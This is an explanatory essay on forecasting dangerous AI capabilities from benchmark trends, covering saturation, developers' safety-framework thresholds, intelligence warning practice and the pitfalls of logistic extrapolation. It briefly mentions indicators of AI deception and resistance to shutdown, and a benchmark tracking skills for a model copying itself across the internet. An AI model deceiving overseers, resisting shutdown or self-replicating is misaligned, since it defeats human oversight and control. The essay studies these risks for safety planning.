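# Turning AI benchmark trends into probabilistic warnings of dangerous capabilities

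## What a benchmark-based warning claims

A benchmark-based warning estimates the probability that AI models will have a particular dangerous capability by a given date. The capability might be breaking into a power company's control systems without human help, or guiding an amateur through making a virus. The forecaster bases the estimate on how fast scores on a standard test have risen from one model to the next. Governments and AI developers want such forecasts because some responses are slow. Replacing a hospital network's old software can take years, while the leading developers release new models every few months.

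### Benchmarks, the frontier and capability thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A familiar example is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Expert validators answered every question correctly, and at most one of three non-experts did so on each. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the testing company Vals AI, reports scores of 31% for GPT-3.5, 50% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 92% for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026).

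The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date, so it cannot fall. A warning is based on the frontier rather than the average score because one capable model may be enough to cause harm.

On 1 September 2026, the top five models on Vals AI's list for a 198-question benchmark were within 1.5 percentage points of each other, a difference of three questions. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, but readers can learn very little from a gain of about one point at that level. The benchmark is saturated, which means that leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

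Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define the idea precisely by requiring that the leading scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores bunch together well below that maximum, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. To measure the bunching, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. They then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error.

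For GPQA Diamond the gap is 0.015. With all 198 questions counted, the standard error is about 0.023, R is 0.67 and the index is 0.64, which falls in the "moderate" band. By default, however, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here about 14, so that very large benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because they are large. This raises the index to 0.97, in the "very high" band. The label evidently depends a good deal on which count is used. When they switched their whole sample from the square root to the full count, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92). With the default setting, 29 of their 60 benchmarks showed saturation.

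A benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, is often below 100% because some questions have wrong answers in the key. For example, when the research group Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark and allowed for 10% to be safe. The scores in that article are long out of date. Few benchmarks come with that much information about errors, and Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling.

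A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer, regulator or law calls for stronger safeguards. Several developers have written such thresholds into their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the threshold at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". That point can move as existing tools improve and society adapts, so the paper expects developers to revise their thresholds. Because the definition includes no test score, a warning has to connect the frontier, which is a number on a test, to a claim about consequences in the world.

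### The full statement and its four inferences

Stated in full, a warning gives the probability p, based on a set of benchmark scores, that capability C will exist by date T, and the action A that we take at p. In an invented example, given scores on hacking tasks up to November 2026, there is a 40% probability that by the end of 2027 some model can run a months-long intrusion into a power company unaided. At 40%, the energy ministry starts paying to replace old control systems.

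People often leave out parts of this. Without T, no outcome could show that the warning was wrong. Without p, readers each have to guess the probability. Without A, the warning is a forecast that doesn't require anyone to act. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, think this last omission is one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts, because officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a given course of action would change it.

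Four inferences lead from the scores to the action.

The first inference treats a rising series of scores as evidence that models are steadily improving. It fails if the scores rise for some other reason, such as test questions leaking into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, an older exam covering 57 subjects, in which researchers removed answer options and GPT-4 guessed them correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard.

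To turn a trend into a date, the forecaster extends the trend line until it reaches a chosen value. This fails if the pace changes after the last data point. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) bases much of its case against prediction on this weakness, arguing that capabilities can emerge abruptly and that experts' estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

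The warning next infers real ability from the score, an inference that fails if the test leaves out whatever makes the real task hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls such measures inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard. AISI's tasks also cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) went further and called existing benchmarks poorly suited to assessing strategic risk.

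The last inference, from a model's ability to actual harm, fails if something other than the model prevents the harm, such as materials that are hard to get or defenders who have the same tools. It can also fail in the other direction, if a weaker ability than anyone had thought dangerous turns out to be enough to cause harm. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, partly because research on how AI could cause harm is still at an early stage.

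The probability p depends on the first three inferences, and the choice of A depends heavily on the fourth. This matters when reading a chart. A shaded band around a trend line usually expresses doubt about where the line will go, and says nothing about whether the score stands for the ability. Suppose the trend gives a 70% chance that the frontier passes a chosen score by date T, and call that event X. Suppose also that a model above that score has a 60% chance of really having the ability, and that there is a 10% chance of the ability turning up even if no model gets that far. Then

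P(C) = P(X) × P(C given X) + P(not X) × P(C given not X) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Someone who reports the 70% as the probability of the capability has skipped the third inference.

### How a warning differs from a test

Developers and government institutes also test finished models for dangerous capabilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes such tests as examining what a model can "enable a particular actor—or, in some cases, itself—to accomplish". These tests need no trend or date, so they rely on only the last two of the four inferences. Testers must also put enough work into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that bring out a model's best performance, or they will underestimate the model.

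A test gives little lead time, which is the time between a warning and the arrival of the capability it warned of. It can only find a capability that already exists, even if only on the developer's own computers. A warning is useful only if its lead time is at least as long as the response takes. A test is enough for holding back a release, which takes a day. But replacing control systems across a country takes years, so a test result a few weeks before release is almost no help.

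*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that there is merit in "if-then" rules, which settle in advance who will act and how once a model reaches a threshold, so nobody needs to predict when that will happen. This seems right for responses that are quick or already prepared. But if preparation is slow and expensive, somebody still needs a forecast to decide when to start paying for it. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues want demonstrated capabilities to guide security measures, but they also want governments to assume the shorter plausible timelines when building the means to detect those capabilities.

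Forecasts also need to be calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability will happen. A single warning can't show calibration, because an event given 70% should still fail to happen three times in ten. Even ten such forecasts are weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from five to nine of them come true. Forecasters therefore need long records, which they grade with scoring rules. Questions about benchmark scores can supply such a record because they resolve every few months, but questions about rare or unprecedented capabilities mostly cannot. Sarma and colleagues also caution that good calibration on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long and vague ones.

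### Indicators and warning in intelligence work

Intelligence services met most of these problems decades ago. *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987), which draws on Cynthia Grabo's thirty years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, traces their method to the late 1940s. The Berlin blockade had led analysts to list things a country might do before going to war, such as mobilising reserves or requisitioning transport. They called these actions indicators, and evidence that one was happening an indication. The practice became known as Indications and Warning. After North Korea's surprise attack in June 1950, the US government set up an interagency Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and lasted 25 years.

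Grabo separates tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or can no longer be called back, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures. A test of a finished model is closer to tactical warning, while a forecast from benchmark trends is an attempt at strategic warning. She also holds that a warning is useless until it reaches and convinces the decision-maker. The National Intelligence University (2024) similarly describes warning as communication meant to prompt and enable a response. The full statement therefore includes A.

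She also says that all warnings are judgments of probability. A warning does not always need high odds to prompt action. She thinks that even a 10% probability of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, stated in early December 1941, would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. But false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so warnings that had been valid when issued looked false afterwards, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real attack of 10 May 1940. Waiting for certainty does not solve this problem. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning meeting at which officers agreed that their plan should define "unambiguous warning" and then argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as one.

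The wording of a probabilistic warning matters because people can read the same phrase as very different odds. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent, who had helped write the estimate, had about 65% in mind, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed a table that assigned numerical odds to such expressions.

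| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that putting numbers on such judgments was false precision, and the CIA's later note on the essay concedes that his efforts to do so did not prevail. Forecasters who work from benchmarks should find this easier because they start with numbers, but the essay's opening story, about a briefing on a foreign airfield, also holds a caution for them. A photograph shows that the airfield exists and has a 10,000-foot runway, so those are facts. The claim that it is a military airfield is a judgment from strong evidence. The claim that the other side will lengthen the runway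 is a guess about something it may not yet have decided. A benchmark score is like the facts from the photograph. What the score implies about real ability is a judgment, and even when the score is precise, a forecast of what models will be able to do next year is closer to the guess about the runway.

Several groups have recently applied the method to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI systems, including deception and resistance to being shut down. It grades the situation from level 0, where nobody has observed any of the indicators, to level 5, where the means of control have broken down. The grades are based on behaviour people have already seen, in experiments or in use, and not on benchmark trends, and they don't include estimates of when the next level will come. AISI comes closer to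 tracking trends, using a benchmark called RepliBench to follow the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that leading models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at the later ones.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to watch several such measures in real time, including the length of tasks that models can complete and their scores on benchmarks that developers cannot see. They advise against letting any of these measures trigger a response automatically. They point out that models have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Their account of what happened is fair, but it is weaker as an argument against fixing responses in advance, because few if any of those milestones came with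 an agreed response.

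## Choosing the capability to warn about and the score that stands for it

A forecaster choosing which capability to warn about can start with AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out in advance how the developer will respond to particular capabilities. Very few frameworks define their capability thresholds numerically, so the forecaster has to find a test whose score can stand in for the written description.

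### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and since April 2026 it has also included lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. The table gives a shortened version of the current wording where the three documents overlap.

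| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic weapons. Separately, replaces the rare specialists needed for new ones |
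| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and runs new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| AI research | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress. At a higher level, can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

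To measure any of these, a tester first needs a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and, for new weapons, Anthropic uses the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is better for this purpose than the "existing tools" in Google DeepMind's 2025 technical paper. If the baseline rises with every release, many small improvements could add up to great danger without any one model crossing the threshold.

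The wording leaves other quantities unspecified. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model might meet the first reading years before the second. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

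The thresholds for AI research are more exact. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, is also numerical in principle, but it is hard to measure and is discussed separately later.

Numbers like these are unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On whether a framework sets quantitative thresholds for its risk indicators, eight of the twelve scored 10% or below, where 10% means that the framework barely covers the criterion. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the increase in what a person can do with AI help)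 without specifying how much is meaningful. No developer expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity.

The scores involve judgment and predate Anthropic's current policy. They also cover only what the frameworks contain, so they miss any numbers that a developer publishes elsewhere or keeps private. One case suggests that the vagueness isn't always due to a lack of suitable tests. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

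These documents now matter in law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The text published in July 2025 also asks signatories to define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give either a range of dates or a probability distribution, so they need not state a probability. Anyone using these estimates should check which definitions they use, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance, may define catastrophic risk differently from its Preparedness Framework.

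### The gap before the capability threshold

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template policy for developers who are behind the frontier. The policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, distinguishes two scores. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model would score if it had the capability. The early-warning threshold is a lower score, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The gap between the two scores gives the developer time to prepare after a model crosses the threshold.

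Google DeepMind (2024) originally promised to test models often enough to give notice when one was approaching a critical capability level. Its current framework uses alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. A threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test results, and the framework gives no numbers for it. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close the capability is and draw up a response. If they judge that the capability is still distant and the risk acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders can't judge whether it was without published numbers.

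The size of the gap should follow from how fast models improve and how long people need to react. Suppose that the frontier gains g points a month, that the developer tests every m months, that safeguards take s months to build, and that a measured score may be e points too low. In the worst case a model crosses the early-warning threshold just after a test, so

gap = g × (m + s) + e.

If scores rise 2 points a month, tests run every 3 months, safeguards take 5 months and the error is 4 points, the gap needs to be 20 points. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the gap needs to be 36. Using the fastest plausible pace is safer than using the average, since a gap based on the average will often be too small. The formula also assumes that scores rise at a roughly steady rate, which percentage scores usually don't do near their maximum.

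Taken literally, Google DeepMind's definition accounts for m but not s. An alert just before the critical level would satisfy it, even if the safeguards took another year. The framework does account for changes in g, because it lets staff test more often or adjust the alert thresholds when progress makes the buffer too small.

Safeguards can take longer than a developer would like. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release while it secured its research systems. It was concerned about a recent security incident and about the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that much of the work on Astra stayed paused longer, until staff could move it to systems that met the new standard. The company also plans to revise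 the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic once used a fixed gap, a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" set out in its first policy in 2023. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. The current policy uses ninefold growth in a year as an example, though to illustrate a different point. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold growth a year, it lasts about five months, so a developer that tested only every six months could pass through the whole buffer between tests.

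Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions of how large one should be. The difficulty was that nobody knew how much more compute would take a model from its current test results to the dangerous capability. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that staff had relied on rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal at the time but added that quantitative predictions may become necessary.

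### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

Low scores and high scores often support different conclusions. METR's template describes tasks that can rule a capability out when a model fails them. Such a task must be a prerequisite, so that a model unable to do it very likely lacks the capability. The failure must also be robust, meaning that the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious person with full access to it might make, including retraining it and giving it the best available tools. Without that effort, a failure may only mean that the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly.

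Passing a prerequisite test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and that 98% of capable models and 70% of incapable ones pass an easy test. Failing it drops the chance to under 2%, but passing raises it only to 26%, so the test is mainly useful for ruling the capability out. A hard test that half of capable models and only 2% of incapable ones pass is better for ruling it in. From the same 20%, a pass raises the chance to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 11%.

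Easy tests stop being useful first because they test prerequisites, which are almost by definition easier than the whole capability, so models learn them sooner. As more models pass without having the capability, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a model has it. Once nearly every new model passes, testers can no longer rely on failures for reassurance that a model lacks the capability. They then need hard tests, which tend to be slow.

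Anthropic (2026), explaining why it rewrote its policy, reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't strongly support the claim that the risk is high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A long trial in a real laboratory didn't settle the matter, partly because newer models were available by the time such studies finished. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

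Sometimes the ambiguity ends quickly. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It ran more tests and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Anthropic has had no such resolution for biology.

A forecaster therefore has to say which kind of score the trend is being projected to reach. Once the frontier passes a rule-out score, the benchmark can no longer rule out the capability, which may arrive then or much later.

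### What makes a benchmark suitable

METR's template for a list of rule-out benchmarks suggests tests of laboratory knowledge for weapons, of finding security flaws for cyberattacks and of programming for AI research, and leaves each developer to fill in the cut-offs. The template treats a model as safe to release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it scores below every cut-off, is behind the general frontier and has had no special training on biological or chemical data. Reaching any cut-off triggers much more thorough testing. Under the template, developers also fit the relation between training compute and score, use it to estimate when their models will reach the cut-offs, and share those estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months.

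The benchmark has to measure an ability that a specific step in the harm requires. General programming puzzles, for example, are only a rough proxy for the ability to automate AI research, since a model could excel at them and still be unable to choose which experiment to run. Similarly, one of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger is that tests exist that closely follow the potential for severe harm. This condition can leave out abilities that are still worrying. OpenAI keeps some of these, such as a model copying itself and acquiring resources, in a research category with no thresholds because it considers the account of how they would cause harm too immature.

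The benchmark also needs room above the cut-off. METR's template lists 2024 reference scores for two tests of laboratory protocols. On the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73% and human experts 79%. On BioLP-Bench, o1 scored 33% and the average expert 38%. The models were about equally close to the experts on both tests, but ProtocolQA had at most 21 points left above the expert score, compared with 62 on BioLP-Bench. BioLP-Bench could therefore, in principle, still distinguish between models far above expert level.

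The tasks should run from easy to hard in a known order. AISI orders its hacking tasks by how long they take a person. If all the tasks were about equally difficult, one frontier model might solve almost none of them and the next almost all, and the benchmark would give no warning.

Finally, testing the same model twice should give about the same score. Using more tasks helps. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 tasks and 2.5 points with 400. It also helps to score by computer and to keep the prompts, tools and computing time comparable across models, or at least to record them.

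Relevance trades off against reliability. The most relevant test of whether a model helps novices is to give novices a task with and without it, but such a study takes months and yields one data point, and a trend needs many. OpenAI runs quick tests often and occasionally checks them against deeper studies, which is probably the best compromise available for forecasting.

### From a novice's cyberattack to a cut-off

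Meta's framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, gives an example of turning a danger into a test. The feared outcome is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. In the scenario, a chain of techniques used against a fully patched system ends in ransom or theft. The ability to test for is reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges (hacking exercises) at a professional level.

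The table does the same for a vaguer danger, that a model "helps a novice run a cyberattack". The benchmark is eyeballvul, which tests whether models can find known security flaws in open-source code and is one of those named in METR's template. It uses an F1 score, which falls when a model misses real flaws or reports false ones. The best score listed in the template is 14.1%, from Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model.

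| Narrower statement | What it leaves out | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| With the model, one in ten people without security training can break into a medium-sized company's fully patched network and lock its data, which they could not do with 2021 tools | Expert attackers, fraud, badly maintained networks | Harm before the warning |
| The model finds a flaw that lets the attacker in | Every later step of the attack | False alarm |
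| | Ways in that need no new flaw, such as a stolen password | Harm before the warning |
| The model finds such flaws by itself | Whether a novice could direct it and notice its mistakes | False alarm |
| The model does well on eyeballvul | Turning a flaw into a working attack, software that isn't open source, defenders who respond | False alarm |
| The frontier reaches an F1 score of 30% | Any firm basis for the number | Either |

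Suppose security specialists estimate that a model with the capability would score about 50%. Subtracting the 20-point gap calculated earlier gives an early-warning threshold of 30%. The gap follows from stated assumptions that others can check, but the 50% is an opinion, and changing it by ten points would move the threshold by ten points.

The stolen password is the most serious problem because a rule-out test has to measure a prerequisite, and finding new flaws isn't one if a novice can trick an employee into revealing a password. A score below 30% would then be reassuring only about attacks that depend on new flaws. The forecaster can limit the warning to those attacks or add a benchmark for tricking employees, perhaps one that measures how well models write deceptive messages.

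Recording the likely error at each step also helps when calculating P(C) with the formula given earlier. Errors that lead to false alarms lower the chance that a model above the cut-off has the capability. If an error instead lets harm occur before a warning, it raises the chance that the capability exists even though no model has reached the cut-off.

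## Extrapolating a single benchmark and the problem of saturation

With a benchmark and a cut-off in hand, the obvious next step is to plot the frontier against time and extend the trend until it reaches the cut-off. A straight line soon fails, because a percentage score can't go above 100%. The natural replacement is an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

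y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t0 is the midpoint, when the score reaches half of L. Standard software can fit L, k and t0 to half a dozen scores. The fitted curve often passes close to every one of those scores but can still predict future scores badly.

### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the equation that generates the logistic curve:

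y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

On a logistic curve, the score y increases at a rate of ky(1 − y/L), where k is the initial exponential growth rate, L is the ceiling, and 1 − y/L is a damping factor. While y is small compared with L, the damping factor is close to 1 whatever the value of L, so the curve is almost exponential. Early data therefore give a fairly good estimate of k but almost no information about the ceiling or the midpoint, because both depend on the damping. After the midpoint, new data determine the ceiling but add little information about k.

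Two hypothetical benchmarks both have k = 1, with time measured in years. Scores will eventually approach 100% on the first but never pass 60% on the second.

| Year | L = 1.0, t0 = 4 | L = 0.6, t0 = 3.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% |
| 6 | 88% | 56% |

In year 2 the curves are 0.8 points apart. On a test with 200 items, a score of 12% has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 points, so the first three results can't distinguish the curves. The test would need nearly 7,000 items for the gap to be twice the standard error. With 200 items, the difference becomes clear only in year 4, about five months before the first curve reaches 60%. If 60% is the early-warning threshold, a forecaster who waits until then has almost no lead time left. Forecasting earlier means choosing between a crossing in year 4 and no crossing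 at all.

The two curves start out alike because a logistic curve is approximately L × exp(−k × t0) × exp(kt) early on, so L and t0 affect it only through the product L × exp(−k × t0). An earlier midpoint t0 can therefore always offset a lower ceiling L. Here the product is about 0.018 for both curves.

Better measurement doesn't necessarily reveal a benchmark's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-shaped curves in which growth is exactly exponential until the score reaches half its ceiling, when damping begins. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential phase would fit every ceiling equally well. The logistic formula avoids this problem only by assuming that damping sets in gradually from the start. If that assumption comes from the forecaster's software and not from knowledge of the process, the result is what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious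 certainty".

They also ran a simulation in which they drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.0 and estimated the ceiling from them. Over 500 repetitions the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because they had assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and the noise was larger than the first three true values. They warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far greater than in the average.

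Logistic curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling, L. They put the midpoint close to the present, which implies a ceiling of about twice the current level. One of the paper's examples is a forecast by Peipei Wang and co-authors, published in July 2020, that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in all. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of L as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start.

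A benchmark is easier to extrapolate than an epidemic in one respect, because its ceiling, L, cannot exceed 100%. If the forecaster knows L, early scores are enough to estimate k and t0. But fixing L at 100% will be wrong if many items are faulty, and it rules out in advance a long stall at 60%.

### A plateau forecast and the next model

This bias seems to have affected a prominent forecast in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, and METR had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest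 from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing.

The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, on which a 10% miss counts equally for a one-minute task and a two-hour task. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the raw times and compared errors on that scale, where the few longest horizons dominate. They concede that this comparison isn't fair and describe the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. METR's exponential also fits closely on the logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.98, so we can't choose between the curves by how well they fit.

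According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released departed from the fitted curve. The curve's estimated midpoint was about five months before the last data point, roughly where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a premature fit to put it.

Ge and colleagues also make an argument that a single AI model can't refute. They treat ability as the product of two components, the base model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve. They prove that a product of such curves with staggered midpoints can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last midpoint, and then levels off. If ability works this way, the trend lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and fitting a curve to past scores can't show whether another is coming. The projections from this version stay close to METR's until about July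 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so the chart could not test these projections.

Time horizon has no maximum in principle, but by then METR's chart was close to saturating because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, so those tasks add almost no information about its limits. A reply to the post, apparently from METR's staff, agreed that the model's true time horizon was beyond what the tasks could measure accurately.

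### Noise and faulty items near the top

When L is known to be 100%, converting scores to log-odds turns the logistic curve into a straight line, because the log-odds of a score y, ln(y / (1 − y)), equal k(t − t0). The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and about 2.9 at 95%.

The standard error on the log-odds scale is 1 / √(n × y × (1 − y)), where n is the number of items. For a 200-item test it is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 95%. The error in percentage points shrinks from 3.5 to 1.5 between those scores, but each point near the top represents much more progress. One extra correct answer adds 0.02 to the log-odds at 50% and 0.11 at 95%. If the frontier gains one unit of log-odds a year, an error of 0.32 amounts to about four months of progress, so two tests taken a few months apart provide very little evidence about whether progress has slowed.

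Faulty items make this worse by lowering the ceiling. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's items, and the leading model scores 93%. Over the next year, a new model gains a full unit of log-odds on the sound items. Its score rises only to 94.3%, and a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% calculates a gain of 0.21, so progress seems to have slowed by almost four-fifths even though its rate hasn't changed.

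Correcting for this requires knowing the true ceiling, and experts disagree about it even for well-studied benchmarks. OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified's 500 real software problems in 2024 after having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. Epoch AI judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes remaining flaws, including tests too narrow to accept every correct fix.

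The suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not last long either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited those tasks and found serious flaws in about 30% of them, as reported in NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Even if the best model passed every sound task, about 70% of the total, it must also have passed at least a third of the flawed ones to score 80.3%. Perhaps some tests accept wrong answers, or the model had seen the original fix in training. Subtracting the share of flawed tasks from 100% therefore doesn't give the ceiling. To estimate it, someone has to work out which flaws make a task impossible and which make it too easy.

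Leading developers may also stop reporting scores on a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test, while developers of Indian models still did. Developers may omit a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, such as cost. In either case, a forecaster who plots only the published scores would see progress at the frontier flatten because the leading models' scores are missing.

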